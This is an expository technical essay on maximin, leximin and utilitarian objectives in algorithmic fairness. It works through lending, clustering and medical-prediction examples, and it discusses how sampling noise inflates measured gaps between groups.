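Applying maximin to every system in a society does not guarantee the best result for the worst-off overall. Franke (2024) identifies this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), written in response, also argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make society fair.

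Suppose two groups each apply for a car loan and a home loan, and that the loans are equally valuable. Each lender can approve 40% of both groups or choose an unequal policy:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal policy at either lender | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Unequal car loans | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Unequal home loans | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under maximin, each lender chooses the equal policy, so members of both groups receive 0.80 loans on average. If both lenders chose the unequal policy, the average would be 1.00 in both groups. Lenders who minimise the largest gap make the same inferior choice.

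Limits on gaps carry over to some extent when systems are combined. If every system has equal rates across groups, the groups also receive the same number of favourable outcomes in total. If two lenders each keep the gap to 0.05, the combined gap is at most 0.10. Similarly, under maximin, the lowest combined rate is at least the sum of the separate minimums. However, the best choices for each system separately are not necessarily the best together.

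Gaps that are each within the limit can also add up to a large disadvantage. Someone who faces 20 decisions, each with a 0.05 lower chance of success because of their group, can expect one fewer favourable outcome. An auditor who checks each system separately would find that all 20 meet the limit.

### Why relative position can matter

The best independent argument for minimising the largest gap may be that Rawls's difference principle is too permissive. A company might develop speech recognition for young people in large cities, arguing that their quick feedback will eventually improve it for everyone. The principle could permit the initial inequality if this were the best way to help the worst-served users, but the promised improvements may never arrive. A limit on the largest gap would require the company to address the inequality now.

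Large gaps can also make future performance worse. People may stop using software that works poorly for them, so the company collects less data from them and serves them even less well. A gap can also indicate that a model relies on patterns specific to one group, which makes it likely to fail as its users change. And people judge a product partly by how well it works for others, so early praise from the best-served group can make everyone else more disappointed.

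A Rawlsian could accept these points, because they all concern harm to the worst-served users over time. They show that a large gap can be an early warning of a low minimum, but not that the gap is bad if the worst-served group really benefits. Requiring equal performance from the start could also delay a useful product for everyone, including the people it would serve least well.

### Looking beyond the worst pair

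The largest gap depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so it stayed at 0.40 in the last section's example when group 2's rate under policy A fell to 0.30 and group 3's rose to 0.70.

One reply is to compare the next-largest gaps whenever the largest are tied, and to continue down the list if necessary. This lexicographic comparison is the same one that turns maximin into leximin. Policy A has one gap of 0.40, four of 0.20 and one of zero. After the change, it has four of 0.40 and two of zero. The second-largest gap has risen from 0.20 to 0.40, so the original policy is better on this comparison.

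The repaired rule also satisfies the strict transfer principle, applied to disparity, because of its connection to the total gap. If one raises each gap to a power before adding them, a transfer from a higher-rate group to a lower-rate group of the same size always reduces the sum, as long as the two groups keep their order. As the power grows without limit, the comparison becomes lexicographic.

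But comparing the next-largest gap can make a group's improvement count as a worse outcome. Suppose three groups have rates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the middle one rises to 0.65. The largest gap stays at 0.40, while the next-largest rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The lexicographic rule therefore ranks the change as worse, although one group has gained and nobody has lost, whereas leximin ranks it as better.

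The lexicographic rule also adds nothing to minimising the largest gap unless the largest gaps are exactly equal. Suppose one policy gives one group a rate of 0.30, ten groups 0.50 and one group 0.70. A second policy gives six of these groups 0.30 and the other six 0.69. The first policy has one gap of 0.40 and 20 of 0.20, while the second has 36 gaps of 0.39. The rule selects the second because 0.39 is less than 0.40, even though five groups drop from 0.50 to 0.30 and the group already at 0.30 gains nothing.

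A lender could treat gaps within 0.01 of each other as tied, but this can produce a cycle. Imagine three policies with the following gaps:

| Policy | Largest gap | Next-largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Q | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| R | 0.416 | 0.250 |

P and Q are tied on the largest gap, so Q is better because its next-largest gap is smaller. R is better than Q for the same reason. But the largest gaps of P and R differ by more than 0.01, so P is better than R.

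Rounding all gaps to fixed steps avoids the cycle, but the ranking can then depend on the size of the steps. In the example with twelve groups, rounding to the nearest 0.01 changes nothing. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 makes both largest gaps 0.40, and the policy with ten groups at 0.50 becomes the better one.

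## Optimising group outcomes instead of gaps

The measures of disparity discussed so far combine differences between groups. A designer can instead apply the sum and the maximum to how well or badly each group fares, which is what the utilitarian and maximin functions do. In machine learning the usual starting point is a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. A group's average loss is its risk, written Rᵢ for group i. The two objectives are then:

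utilitarian: minimise R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ

minimax: minimise max(R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ)

The second is maximin with the sign reversed, since lower losses are better. Researchers call it minimax group fairness.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over people, which matches neither objective exactly. A group with 0.4% of the records has almost no influence on the model, whereas the utilitarian sum over groups gives it the same weight as any other group. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that minimax is still utilitarian within each group, because a group's risk is an average over its members.

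### Avoiding unnecessary harm

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) treats each group's risk as a separate objective. One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, where one group's risk can fall only if another's rises. Martinez and colleagues choose the model on this front with the lowest worst-group risk. Restricting the choice to the front matters because two models can have the same worst-group risk while one of them is needlessly bad for the other groups.

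With two groups, minimising the largest group risk and minimising the gap select the same point on the Pareto front. Suppose group 1 has the higher risk. Moving along the front to lower its risk raises group 2's risk, so the largest risk and the gap shrink together. Both stop shrinking where the two risks are equal or, if they are never equal, at the model with the lowest risk for group 1.

With three groups the two criteria can conflict, as in this invented example:

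| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Largest risk | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Neither model dominates the other, because Y is better for group 2 and worse for the other two groups. Under Y the gap is smaller, but the worst-served group does worse.

Martinez and colleagues also prove that no model with exactly equal risks can be better for any group than the minimax model. Let c be the risk that every group has under an equal-risk model, and let M be the worst group risk under the minimax model. M can't exceed c, because the minimax model minimises the worst group risk. Every group's risk under the minimax model is at most M, so it is also at most c.

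In the lending example, policy C treats all groups equally but refuses a larger share of every group than policy D does. Under D, the worst-off group has a lower refusal rate than the worst-off group under any other policy.

The result does not extend to models with small but unequal risks, since Y has a narrower gap than X and is better for group 2. It also applies only to equality in the loss that the designer minimises, so it does not cover equal approval rates if the loss measures prediction errors. A policymaker who insists on equal risks can start from the minimax model and worsen its predictions for the better-served groups until every group has risk M. No equal-risk model in the original class has risks below M.

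Equalising risks often requires this kind of harm because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict. For two common loss functions, Martinez and colleagues split a group's risk into two parts. One is the loss that remains even with the best possible predictions for that group. The other measures how far the shared model departs from those predictions.

Suppose each applicant has a 90% chance of repaying a loan in one group and a 60% chance in another. The Brier score, a loss function, adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities for both outcomes. The lowest achievable risks are 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for the first group and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for the second. Without more informative data, a lender can make these risks equal only by making worse predictions for the first group.

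### Finding the minimax model

A designer can reach points on the Pareto front by minimising a weighted sum of the risks:

μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ + … + μₖRₖ, where the weights are positive and add up to 1

Martinez and colleagues show that if the set of models and the loss functions are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimises some weighted sum of the groups' losses. The minimax model therefore also minimises a weighted utilitarian objective. A utilitarian would choose the weights in advance, whereas the minimax weights depend on which groups are hardest to serve.

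Their algorithm, APStar, searches for these weights by repeatedly retraining the model:

1. Train a model with some initial weights and record its worst risk.
2. Find the groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst risk so far.
3. Move weight towards those groups and retrain.
4. Keep the new model if its worst risk is the lowest yet, then return to step 2.

For example, with four equally weighted groups and a mixing parameter of one-half, the first adjustment raises the worst group's weight from 0.25 to 0.625 and lowers the others to 0.125. The adjustments then get smaller until a retrained model improves on the best result. Martinez and colleagues found that the algorithm converged in their tests, but they had no proof that it always does. The algorithm needs each person's group membership during training but not when the finished model makes predictions.

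In their main experiment, they predicted whether intensive-care patients would die, using clinical notes from a Boston hospital. They formed eight groups by combining age, ethnicity and whether the patient actually died. The smallest group had 0.4% of the patients and the largest 57%. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the largest gap in percentage points.

| Method | Average over patients | Average over groups | Worst group | Largest gap |
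|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then adjusted towards equal accuracy | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Equal sampling, which corresponds to the utilitarian sum over groups, accounts for most of the improvement in the worst group. Minimax adds another 5.8 points for that group but lowers average accuracy over patients by 3.2 points. The final adjustment narrows the gap further without helping the worst group.

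These numbers are weaker evidence of discrimination than they might seem. The researchers included death as a group characteristic because ordinary training performed poorly for patients who died. Much of the 80.5-point gap is therefore probably between patients who died and patients who survived, not between ethnic or age groups.

The effect was much smaller on the Adult income dataset, with men and women as the groups. Ordinary logistic regression was 92.3% accurate for women and 80.5% for men, and the minimax version was 91.9% accurate for women and 81.0% for men. The gap barely changed because the model could not get much more accurate for men.

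Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, use a different approach, treating the problem as a game. For plain minimax fairness, a learner chooses a model and an adversary chooses the weights on the groups:

minimise over models, maximise over weights: w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The adversary's best response to any model is to put all the weight on the group with the highest risk, so the learner's best strategy is to minimise the highest group risk. Cousins's game about the original position has the same structure.

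An algorithm simulates the game over many rounds. In each round, the learner adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, and the adversary responds with the weights that maximise the new model's loss. The learner uses a "no-regret" method, so its average loss over the rounds ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Together, the models from all the rounds approximate the minimax solution.

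For yes-or-no decisions, the solution can be a random choice between classifiers. For example, one classifier might have error rates of 0.50 and 0.10 for two groups, and another 0.10 and 0.50. Each has a worst group error of 0.50, but choosing between them by a coin toss gives both groups an expected error of 0.30.

A separate model for each group would remove the trade-off, since every group would get the model that suits it best. Diana and colleagues give three reasons for using a single model. People can belong to several overlapping groups, the law may forbid using group membership in decisions, and a small group can benefit from a model that also learns from other groups' data.

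### Beyond the worst-served group

Minimax does not specify how to treat groups other than the worst-served one. Diana and colleagues propose *lexicographic fairness*, the counterpart of leximin for errors. It first minimises the highest group error, to a value γ₁. Among the models that achieve γ₁, it then minimises the second-highest group error, to a value γ₂, and so on through all the groups.

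Its weakness is that tiny measurement errors can change the solution completely. The table follows an example from Diana and colleagues, with a specific number substituted for their arbitrarily small one:

| Model | Group 1 error | Group 2 error | Group 3 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0.510 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

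The exact lexicographic solution is the first classifier, because any use of the second raises the worst error above 0.500. But if the designer slightly overestimates the lowest possible worst error as 0.505, the mixture is allowed, and it is chosen because its second-highest error is much lower. Group 2's error then falls from 0.500 to 0.250, while group 3's rises from 0 to 0.250.

Diana and colleagues respond by recalculating each later target after allowing a small error in the earlier ones. Under their definition, both the first classifier and the mixture can count as approximately fair. This makes the definition usable with real data, but it doesn't settle the choice between groups 2 and 3.

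A limit on the second-highest group error is also hard for standard algorithms to handle because it is not convex. Two models can both meet the limit while a mixture of them exceeds it. For example, error rates of (0.50, 0) and (0, 0.50) both have a second-highest error of zero, but an equal mixture has error rates of (0.25, 0.25), so its second-highest error is 0.25.

Diana and colleagues therefore limit the sum of the errors for every pair of groups, every set of three, and so on. Twelve groups give 4,095 combinations, including the single groups. The algorithm doesn't have to check each one, because the largest sum for any number of groups comes from the groups with the highest errors.

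### Both objectives in clustering

*Welfare-Centric Clustering* , which applies the sum and the maximum to group disutilities, also provides algorithms for both objectives. A clustering algorithm chooses a set of centres and assigns each person to one of them. A group's disutility depends on how far its members are from their centres and on how much its share of each cluster differs from its share of the population:

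disutility = [w × distance + (1 − w) × imbalance]/group size

Here w sets the balance between the two concerns, and the imbalance counts more in larger clusters.

The sum and the maximum of disutilities, unlike those of gaps, can rank outcomes differently even when there are only two groups. For example, disutilities of 0.10 and 0.50 have a lower sum than disutilities of 0.35 and 0.35, but a higher maximum.

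In the paper's example, two-thirds of the people are blue, one-sixth red and one-sixth green. Each group is at its own location, two units from each of the others, and a fourth location is one unit from all three. If only distance matters and there is one centre, the results are as follows.

| Location of the centre | Red | Blue | Green | Sum over groups | Maximum | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
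| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue group | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |

Standard clustering puts the centre at the blue group because most people are there, while the utilitarian and Rawlsian objectives over groups both put it in the middle. The disagreement is therefore about whether to weight people or groups equally, and a utilitarian who counts people would side with standard clustering.

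Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable in general for both objectives, so the paper uses approximation algorithms that first choose centres and then assign people to them. For the Rawlsian objective, an existing algorithm chooses centres that keep the worst group's average distance low. For the utilitarian objective, the algorithm chooses centres after weighting each person by one divided by the size of their group. A linear program then assigns people to the centres to minimise the largest or the total disutility, depending on the objective. This program may split one person between several centres, so a final step assigns each person to a single centre.

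The guarantees have the same form for both objectives. If the algorithm that chooses the centres is within a factor c of its own optimum, the final disutility is at most 2 + c times the best possible for distances, or 6 + 4c times for squared distances, plus a small additional term. With two equal-sized groups, ten centres and 20,000 people, that term is 0.003 for the Rawlsian objective and 0.004 for the utilitarian one. The factors are loose, since even a perfect choice of centres guarantees only a factor of 10 for squared distances.

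The algorithms performed better in experiments than this guarantee might suggest. On three datasets with two groups each, using 4 to 15 centres and equal weight on distance and imbalance, the Rawlsian algorithm produced a lower worst-group disutility than the earlier methods, and the utilitarian algorithm performed about as well as its best competitor. The researchers tested only the utilitarian algorithm on three groups, defined by the marital status of bank customers, because the available code for choosing the Rawlsian centres was designed for two.

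### Between the sum and the maximum

A designer does not have to choose one of the two extremes. One family of intermediate functions is the power means:

M = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₖᵖ)/k]^(1/p)

M is the average when p = 1 and approaches the lowest value as p goes to −∞. Setting p = 1 − α gives the same ranking as alpha fairness, and M is the equally distributed equivalent from the earlier discussion of inequality indices. At α = 2 (p = −1), the four lending policies score 0.61 for D, 0.46 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.20 for C.

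Rigobon proposes a similar family for losses. The version for groups is

(1/λ) × log[(e^(λR₁) + e^(λR₂) + … + e^(λRₖ))/k]

where λ is positive and a lower score is better. As λ approaches zero, the score approaches the average risk, and as λ grows it approaches the largest risk. If a group's risk is its refusal rate, the four policies score as follows.

| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
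| Near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.800 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.800 | 0.476 |
| 100 | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.800 | 0.586 |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

D is always best and C always worst. As with alpha fairness, B overtakes A only at an extreme setting, here when λ is between 34 and 35.

For small λ, the score is approximately the average risk plus λ/2 times the variance of the risks. The variance equals the sum of the squared gaps over all pairs, divided by k². Rigobon's function therefore resembles a mean with a penalty for gaps, but it satisfies the Pareto principle without an upper limit on λ. Every exponential term rises with its group's risk, so making a group worse off always makes the score worse.

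Rigobon's function keeps the same ranking when the same amount is added to every loss, while alpha fairness keeps it when every utility is multiplied by the same positive number. Rigobon's function is also defined when a group's loss is zero, but alpha fairness with α of 1 or more is undefined when a group's utility is zero.

Rigobon mainly studies individuals instead of groups, and interprets λ as the risk aversion of someone who does not know which person in the dataset they will be. Logistic regression was tested on five datasets. On COMPAS and a dataset about crime in American communities, a higher λ reduced the largest individual loss and raised the average loss. On the other three, it did little for the worst-off individuals. In the COMPAS data, neural networks with more layers reduced the largest individual loss for a given average loss, so the trade-off depends partly on the choice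 of model.

### When maximising welfare produces equal rates

Maximising a welfare function can produce parity even though parity is not the objective. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* examines this for cases where a fixed number of people are selected, such as for loans or job interviews. Each person has a baseline utility and gains a benefit, possibly negative, if selected. The optimal policy under alpha fairness selects the people whose selection raises the welfare score most.

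Suppose an applicant from a better-off group has a baseline of 1 and would gain 1, while an applicant from a protected group has a baseline of 0.5 and would gain 0.6. A utilitarian selects the first applicant, who gains more. At α = 1, selecting the first raises the score by log(2/1) ≈ 0.69 and selecting the second raises it by log(1.1/0.5) ≈ 0.79, so the second applicant gets the place.

The paper compares two groups, assuming that the protected group has a lower baseline and that benefits are evenly spread within each group. In one scenario, benefits range from 0.2 to 1 in the protected group and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the other, and 60% of applicants can be selected. Equal selection rates maximise welfare when α = 0.833. Lower values of α favour the better-off group, and higher values favour the protected group.

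In most of the scenarios, equal rates correspond to an α below 1. The widely used value of 1, known as *proportional fairness*, therefore often means selecting a larger share of the protected group than of the other group. This would be a disparity under both the total gap and the largest gap.

Sometimes no α leads to equal selection rates. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the protected group, for example because they would fail to repay a mortgage and lose their homes. If the lender has to select 80% of all applicants, equal rates would mean selecting 80% of the protected group, including some people who would be harmed. Alpha fairness never recommends selecting people who would be harmed.

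The results differ if the lender compares only qualified applicants. When there are exactly as many places as qualified applicants, the qualified members of both groups have the same chance of selection only if the lender selects all of them and nobody else, which leaves no room for any concern with fairness beyond accuracy. When there are fewer places, equal chances for qualified applicants in both groups usually correspond to a lower α than equal overall selection rates do.

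A third standard requires the share of qualified people among those selected to be the same in both groups. When there are few places, this standard is met almost automatically, because nearly everyone selected is qualified. All these results depend on knowing how much each person would gain, which lenders and employers can rarely measure well.

### Does helping the worst-served group narrow the gap?

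The evidence is mixed on whether optimising group outcomes also narrows gaps. Minimax training narrowed the largest gap sharply in the intensive-care experiment but barely changed it on the Adult dataset. In the lending example, D has a higher lowest approval rate than A but also a wider largest gap.

The gap between groups can narrow without the worst-served group doing better. In Rigobon's results for COMPAS, a higher λ brought the average losses of racial groups closer together but raised both the average and the largest group loss. This is not a direct test of minimax group fairness, because the training objective concerned individuals' losses.

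Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, describe a condition under which narrowing the gap between groups also helps the worse-served group. They study linear prediction for two groups and call a problem "group-balanced" if the model with the smallest gap in errors lies between the models that are best for each group. Shifting weight towards the worse-served group then lowers its error and narrows the gap until the errors are equal. The condition holds, for instance, when outcomes are equally noisy in both groups. If one group has the higher error even under its own best model, narrowing the gap beyond that point raises both groups' errors.

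Researchers do not always separate improving group outcomes from narrowing the gaps between groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), describes Rawlsian fairness as maximising the outcomes of the worst-performing group, but formally defines it as minimising the variance of the groups' average utilities. They reason that all groups have equal utility when the variance is at its minimum, so any further gain for the worst-off would benefit the others equally.

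If approval rates are the utilities, the variances are 0.020 for A, 0.032 for B, 0 for C and 0.037 for D. Minimising the variance therefore ranks the policies C, A, B, D, the reverse of the maximin ranking.

### Frontiers under different principles of justice

Fairness can also trade off against the decision-maker's own interests. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) calculate the best combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision-maker. They build on a 2023 framework by Baumann and colleagues for scoring how decisions affect people. Their method covers equality between groups, maximin, prioritarianism (giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups) and sufficientarianism (requiring every group to reach a minimum level).

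They prove that under all these principles the best rules have the same form. Each group has a cut-off, and the decision depends on whether a person's probability of success is above or below it. The cut-offs can differ between groups, and some rules select people below the cut-off rather than above it.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a lender gains 1 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 0.5 from a default. For an applicant who repays with probability p, the lender's expected gain is 1.5p − 0.5, so a lender concerned only with profit approves everyone with p above 1/3. Suppose also that borrowers gain 1 if they repay and lose 1 if they default, for an expected gain of 2p − 1. If the lender gives weight v to the borrowers' gains, it approves an applicant when

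1.5p − 0.5 + v(2p − 1) ≥ 0

The left side is a straight line in p, so it changes sign at most once. With v = 1 the cut-off rises to about 0.43, because loans to riskier applicants are likely to harm them. With v = −2 the line slopes downwards, so the lender approves only people with p below 0.60.

A negative weight makes no sense under maximin, which never rewards making a group worse off. It can arise when the aim is to reduce a gap, because lowering the better-off group's average gain also narrows the gap. The lender would then refuse that group's most reliable borrowers and approve people whom the loans are likely to harm. Wilms and Heitz show that if every loan has the same positive value to its recipient, as in the four lending policies, the best rules always select the people with the highest probabilities.

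Separate cut-offs for each group may be illegal. Fallah and colleagues note that people commonly interpret American credit law as forbidding lenders from using different models for different groups. But Wilms and Heitz give an example in which an algorithm learned group-specific cut-offs even without access to the protected attribute, which is possible when other features reveal enough about group membership.

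## What happens when the measures are estimated and optimised

A designer can also narrow gaps by changing a model's training data. Duong and Conrad tested the total gap and the largest gap as objectives for choosing those changes.

### Choosing which records to keep

To find a subset with smaller gaps, their program represents each candidate as a list with one entry per record, 1 to keep the record and 0 to drop it. A dataset with thousands of records has far too many subsets to check, so the program uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection:

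1. Create 100 random lists.
2. Score each list by the total gap or the largest gap in its subset.
3. Select good lists and combine them in pairs, taking each entry from one parent or the other at random.
4. Flip 5% of the entries at random and return to step 2.

The search runs for up to 500 generations and stops early after 50 generations without improvement. The best results came from "elitist" selection, which favours the top-scoring lists. The table shows averages over 15 runs.

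| Dataset | Groups | Total gap before | Total gap after | Largest gap before | Largest gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bank | 12 | 4.81 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Duong and Conrad also generated random lists, each keeping about half the records, and picked the best one. This lowered the total only from 4.81 to 4.07 on Bank, but from 1.89 to 0.72 on COMPAS. COMPAS is a much smaller dataset, so dropping half the records at random probably changes the rates of its smaller groups a lot.

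The two "after" columns come from separate searches. Duong and Conrad scored the subsets chosen for a low total only by their total, and those chosen for a low largest gap only by their largest gap. The experiment therefore shows that the program can reduce either measure, but it doesn't test whether choosing the "utilitarian" or the "Rawlsian" objective affects the result.

The bounds that link the two measures show that, on Bank, a total of 1.41 is compatible with a largest gap anywhere from 0.04 to 0.13. The search that minimised the largest gap reached 0.07, so the choice of objective may or may not have mattered. On COMPAS, the total can be at most nine times the largest gap, so the subsets with an average largest gap of 0.01 must have had an average total below 0.14, even allowing for rounding. The search that minimised the total reached only 0.20, so minimising the largest gap did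 better on both measures. A perfect search for the lowest total would have found a total at least as low as the other search did, so on COMPAS the limits of the algorithm mattered more than any conflict between the objectives.

### The dataset that looks worst

The ranking of the datasets depends on the measure. In the original data, Bank has the highest total gap, but COMPAS has the largest single gap. The average gap is about 0.13 for COMPAS, 0.10 for Adult and 0.07 for Bank. Bank is worst by total but best by average because its total adds up 66 gaps, compared with 15 for COMPAS and 10 for Adult.

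The contrast is even sharper after merging each dataset with an equal amount of synthetic data. Before any selection, the merged Bank data has the highest total disparity of the three (1.83) but the smallest maximum gap (0.09). Duong and Conrad noticed this reversal and attributed it to the number of group comparisons.

Adding the synthetic data also reduced Bank's largest gap from 0.25 to 0.09 without any selection. A faithful imitation of the original data would have left the gap roughly unchanged, so the statistical model that generated the records probably lost much of the relationship between people's jobs and their outcomes. A smaller gap in the merged data can therefore mean that the synthetic records are inaccurate. Duong and Conrad warn that synthetic records may have the wrong outcomes, which can lead models trained on them to make more errors on real people.

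### Models trained on the selected data

In their follow-up study on multiple protected attributes, Duong and Conrad removed records only from the training data, tested models on unchanged data, and averaged the results over ten runs. The scores below are the largest gaps, in per cent, either for single attributes or for the subgroups formed by combining them.

| Dataset | Attributes | Before | After | Subgroups before | Subgroups after |
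|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Separate | 20 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Adult | Combined | 31 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank | Separate | 24 | 5 | 48 | 48 |
| Bank | Combined | 33 | 15 | 48 | 46.2 |
| COMPAS | Separate | 30 | 5 | 34 | 34 |
| COMPAS | Combined | 100 | 17 | 34 | 28.8 |

Duong and Conrad report an average reduction of 28%, which is the mean of six drops in percentage points. Half of it comes from the 83-point drop for the combined attributes in COMPAS, and without that case the average is about 17 points. The average reduction relative to the starting values is about 64% over all six cases.

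The COMPAS case is also the hardest to interpret. A gap of 100% means everyone in one subgroup had the favourable outcome and nobody in another did, which suggests these subgroups were tiny. On average, the program deleted 5.2 of the 34 subgroups entirely. A deleted subgroup has no rate, so it no longer counts towards the largest gap. Duong and Conrad say that some deletion seems inevitable when the initial gap is this large, and in their earlier paper they suggest adding a penalty for removing members of minorities.

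The effect on trained models is more encouraging. They trained four types of classifier and measured performance by how reliably each one ranked people with the positive outcome above people without it. Performance fell by only 1% to 3%, while the gaps in the models' predictions usually fell by much more. For example, the largest gap between subgroups in a random forest's predictions on Bank fell from 38% to 15%, while performance fell by 2%. Because the test data were untouched, the program can't have produced this result simply by deleting records that widened the gap. But the result again concerns only the largest gap, so it doesn't show how models trained for a low total disparity would compare.

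### Random error makes groups look more unequal

The rates of the four lending policies were known exactly. A real auditor has to estimate rates from a limited number of people, and each estimate may be too high or too low. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that when one summarises the differences between groups, these errors make the groups look more unequal, on average, than they are.

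The reason is that a gap can't be negative. Suppose two groups have the same true rate. Chance puts the first group's estimate higher in some samples and the second group's higher in others, so the signed differences average out to zero. The absolute difference, however, is positive whenever the two estimates differ. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

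average of |estimated difference| ≥ |true difference|

The total, the average and the largest gap are all convex functions of the rates, so random error inflates all three.

To see by how much, suppose that every group has a true rate of 0.50. With 50 people per group, each estimated rate has a standard error of √(0.50 × 0.50/50), or about 0.07. The table uses a normal approximation to give the gaps an auditor should expect to measure even though no real gap exists.

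| Groups | People per group | Average gap | Total gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.08 | 5.27 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.03 | 1.67 | 0.07 |

At a fixed group size, the average gap stays the same as the number of groups grows, while the total rises in proportion to the number of pairs. With 12 groups of 50 people, the total is expected to exceed the 4.81 measured on Bank, where groups average about 3,400 people. The largest gap also rises, because each extra group adds another chance of an unusually high or low estimate, but it rises more slowly than the total.

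In practice, more groups usually means smaller groups, which raises the average gap too. If an auditor divides 600 people into four groups of 150, the expected average gap is 0.05, compared with 0.08 for 12 groups of 50. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and all six summaries they tested became more inflated as the number of groups grew. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats language groups less equally than age groups only because there are more languages.

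Noise can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the true largest gap is 0.40 for policy A and 0.36 for policy B. With 50 applicants per group, the expected estimates are about 0.40 for A and 0.43 for B. B's estimate is inflated more because B has two groups tied at the top and two at the bottom, and the gap is calculated from whichever group in each pair happens to look more extreme. The expected largest gap ranks the policies correctly only when each group has more than about 170 applicants. The total ranks them correctly even with 50 per group, at about 1.29 for A and 1.59 for B.

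Small groups have a disproportionate effect on the largest gap. Suppose three groups have 1,000 members each and a fourth has only 10, again with a true rate of 0.50 for all. The expected gap is about 0.02 between two large groups and 0.13 between the small group and any of the others. The largest gap will usually involve the small group, so a designer who tries to reduce it may be reacting to the results of a few people. Weighting gaps by population share would nearly eliminate this noise, but it would give little weight to a real disadvantage faced by the small group.

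### Correcting for the noise

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates, here half the average squared gap, because its inflation has a simple formula. For estimated rates,

expected variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of a rate r in a group of n people is r(1 − r)/n. With rates of 0.50 and 50 people per group, it is 0.005, so an auditor should expect to measure a variance of 0.005 between the groups' rates even if the true rates are all equal. Subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance removes this inflation. Lum and colleagues replace any negative result with zero.

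An auditor also needs to know how uncertain the corrected figure is. A common method is bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. But each new sample adds a second round of random error to the error already in the data. The sampling variance becomes

2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n²

which is 0.0099 in the example, almost twice the original amount. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract this larger quantity from each bootstrap result. They checked the method on simulated data with 100 groups and about 5,000 people, counting how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

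| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed their conclusion about a classifier trained on a real dataset, Adult. They compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age bands. Some groups were very small, and the oldest age band made up only 0.1% of the test data. Without the correction, the intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which would suggest clear disparities. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out that the classifier treated the groups equally, though they don't show that it did.

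Lum and colleagues have no comparable formula for the largest gap. The same problem affects any measure that singles out the worst group, including the minimax objective, because a group can look worst partly by chance. Medical statisticians face it when they look for patients whom a drug doesn't help. In a simulation in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), the standard method identified the worst subgroup correctly only 51% of the time. It also understated the drug's benefit in the subgroup it picked by 0.29 on a logarithmic scale, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 81% of the time. Shrinkage, which pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the others, raised correct identification to 63%, reduced the bias to 0.11 and increased the intervals' coverage to 91%.

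### How many people an audit needs

An auditor needs about 770 people from each of two groups to estimate the gap between their rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if both rates are near 0.50. Halving the margin of error quadruples this number. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) measures the effort an audit requires by the number of samples from the smaller group. If that group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample of all applicants would need about 77,000 people to include 770 from the group.

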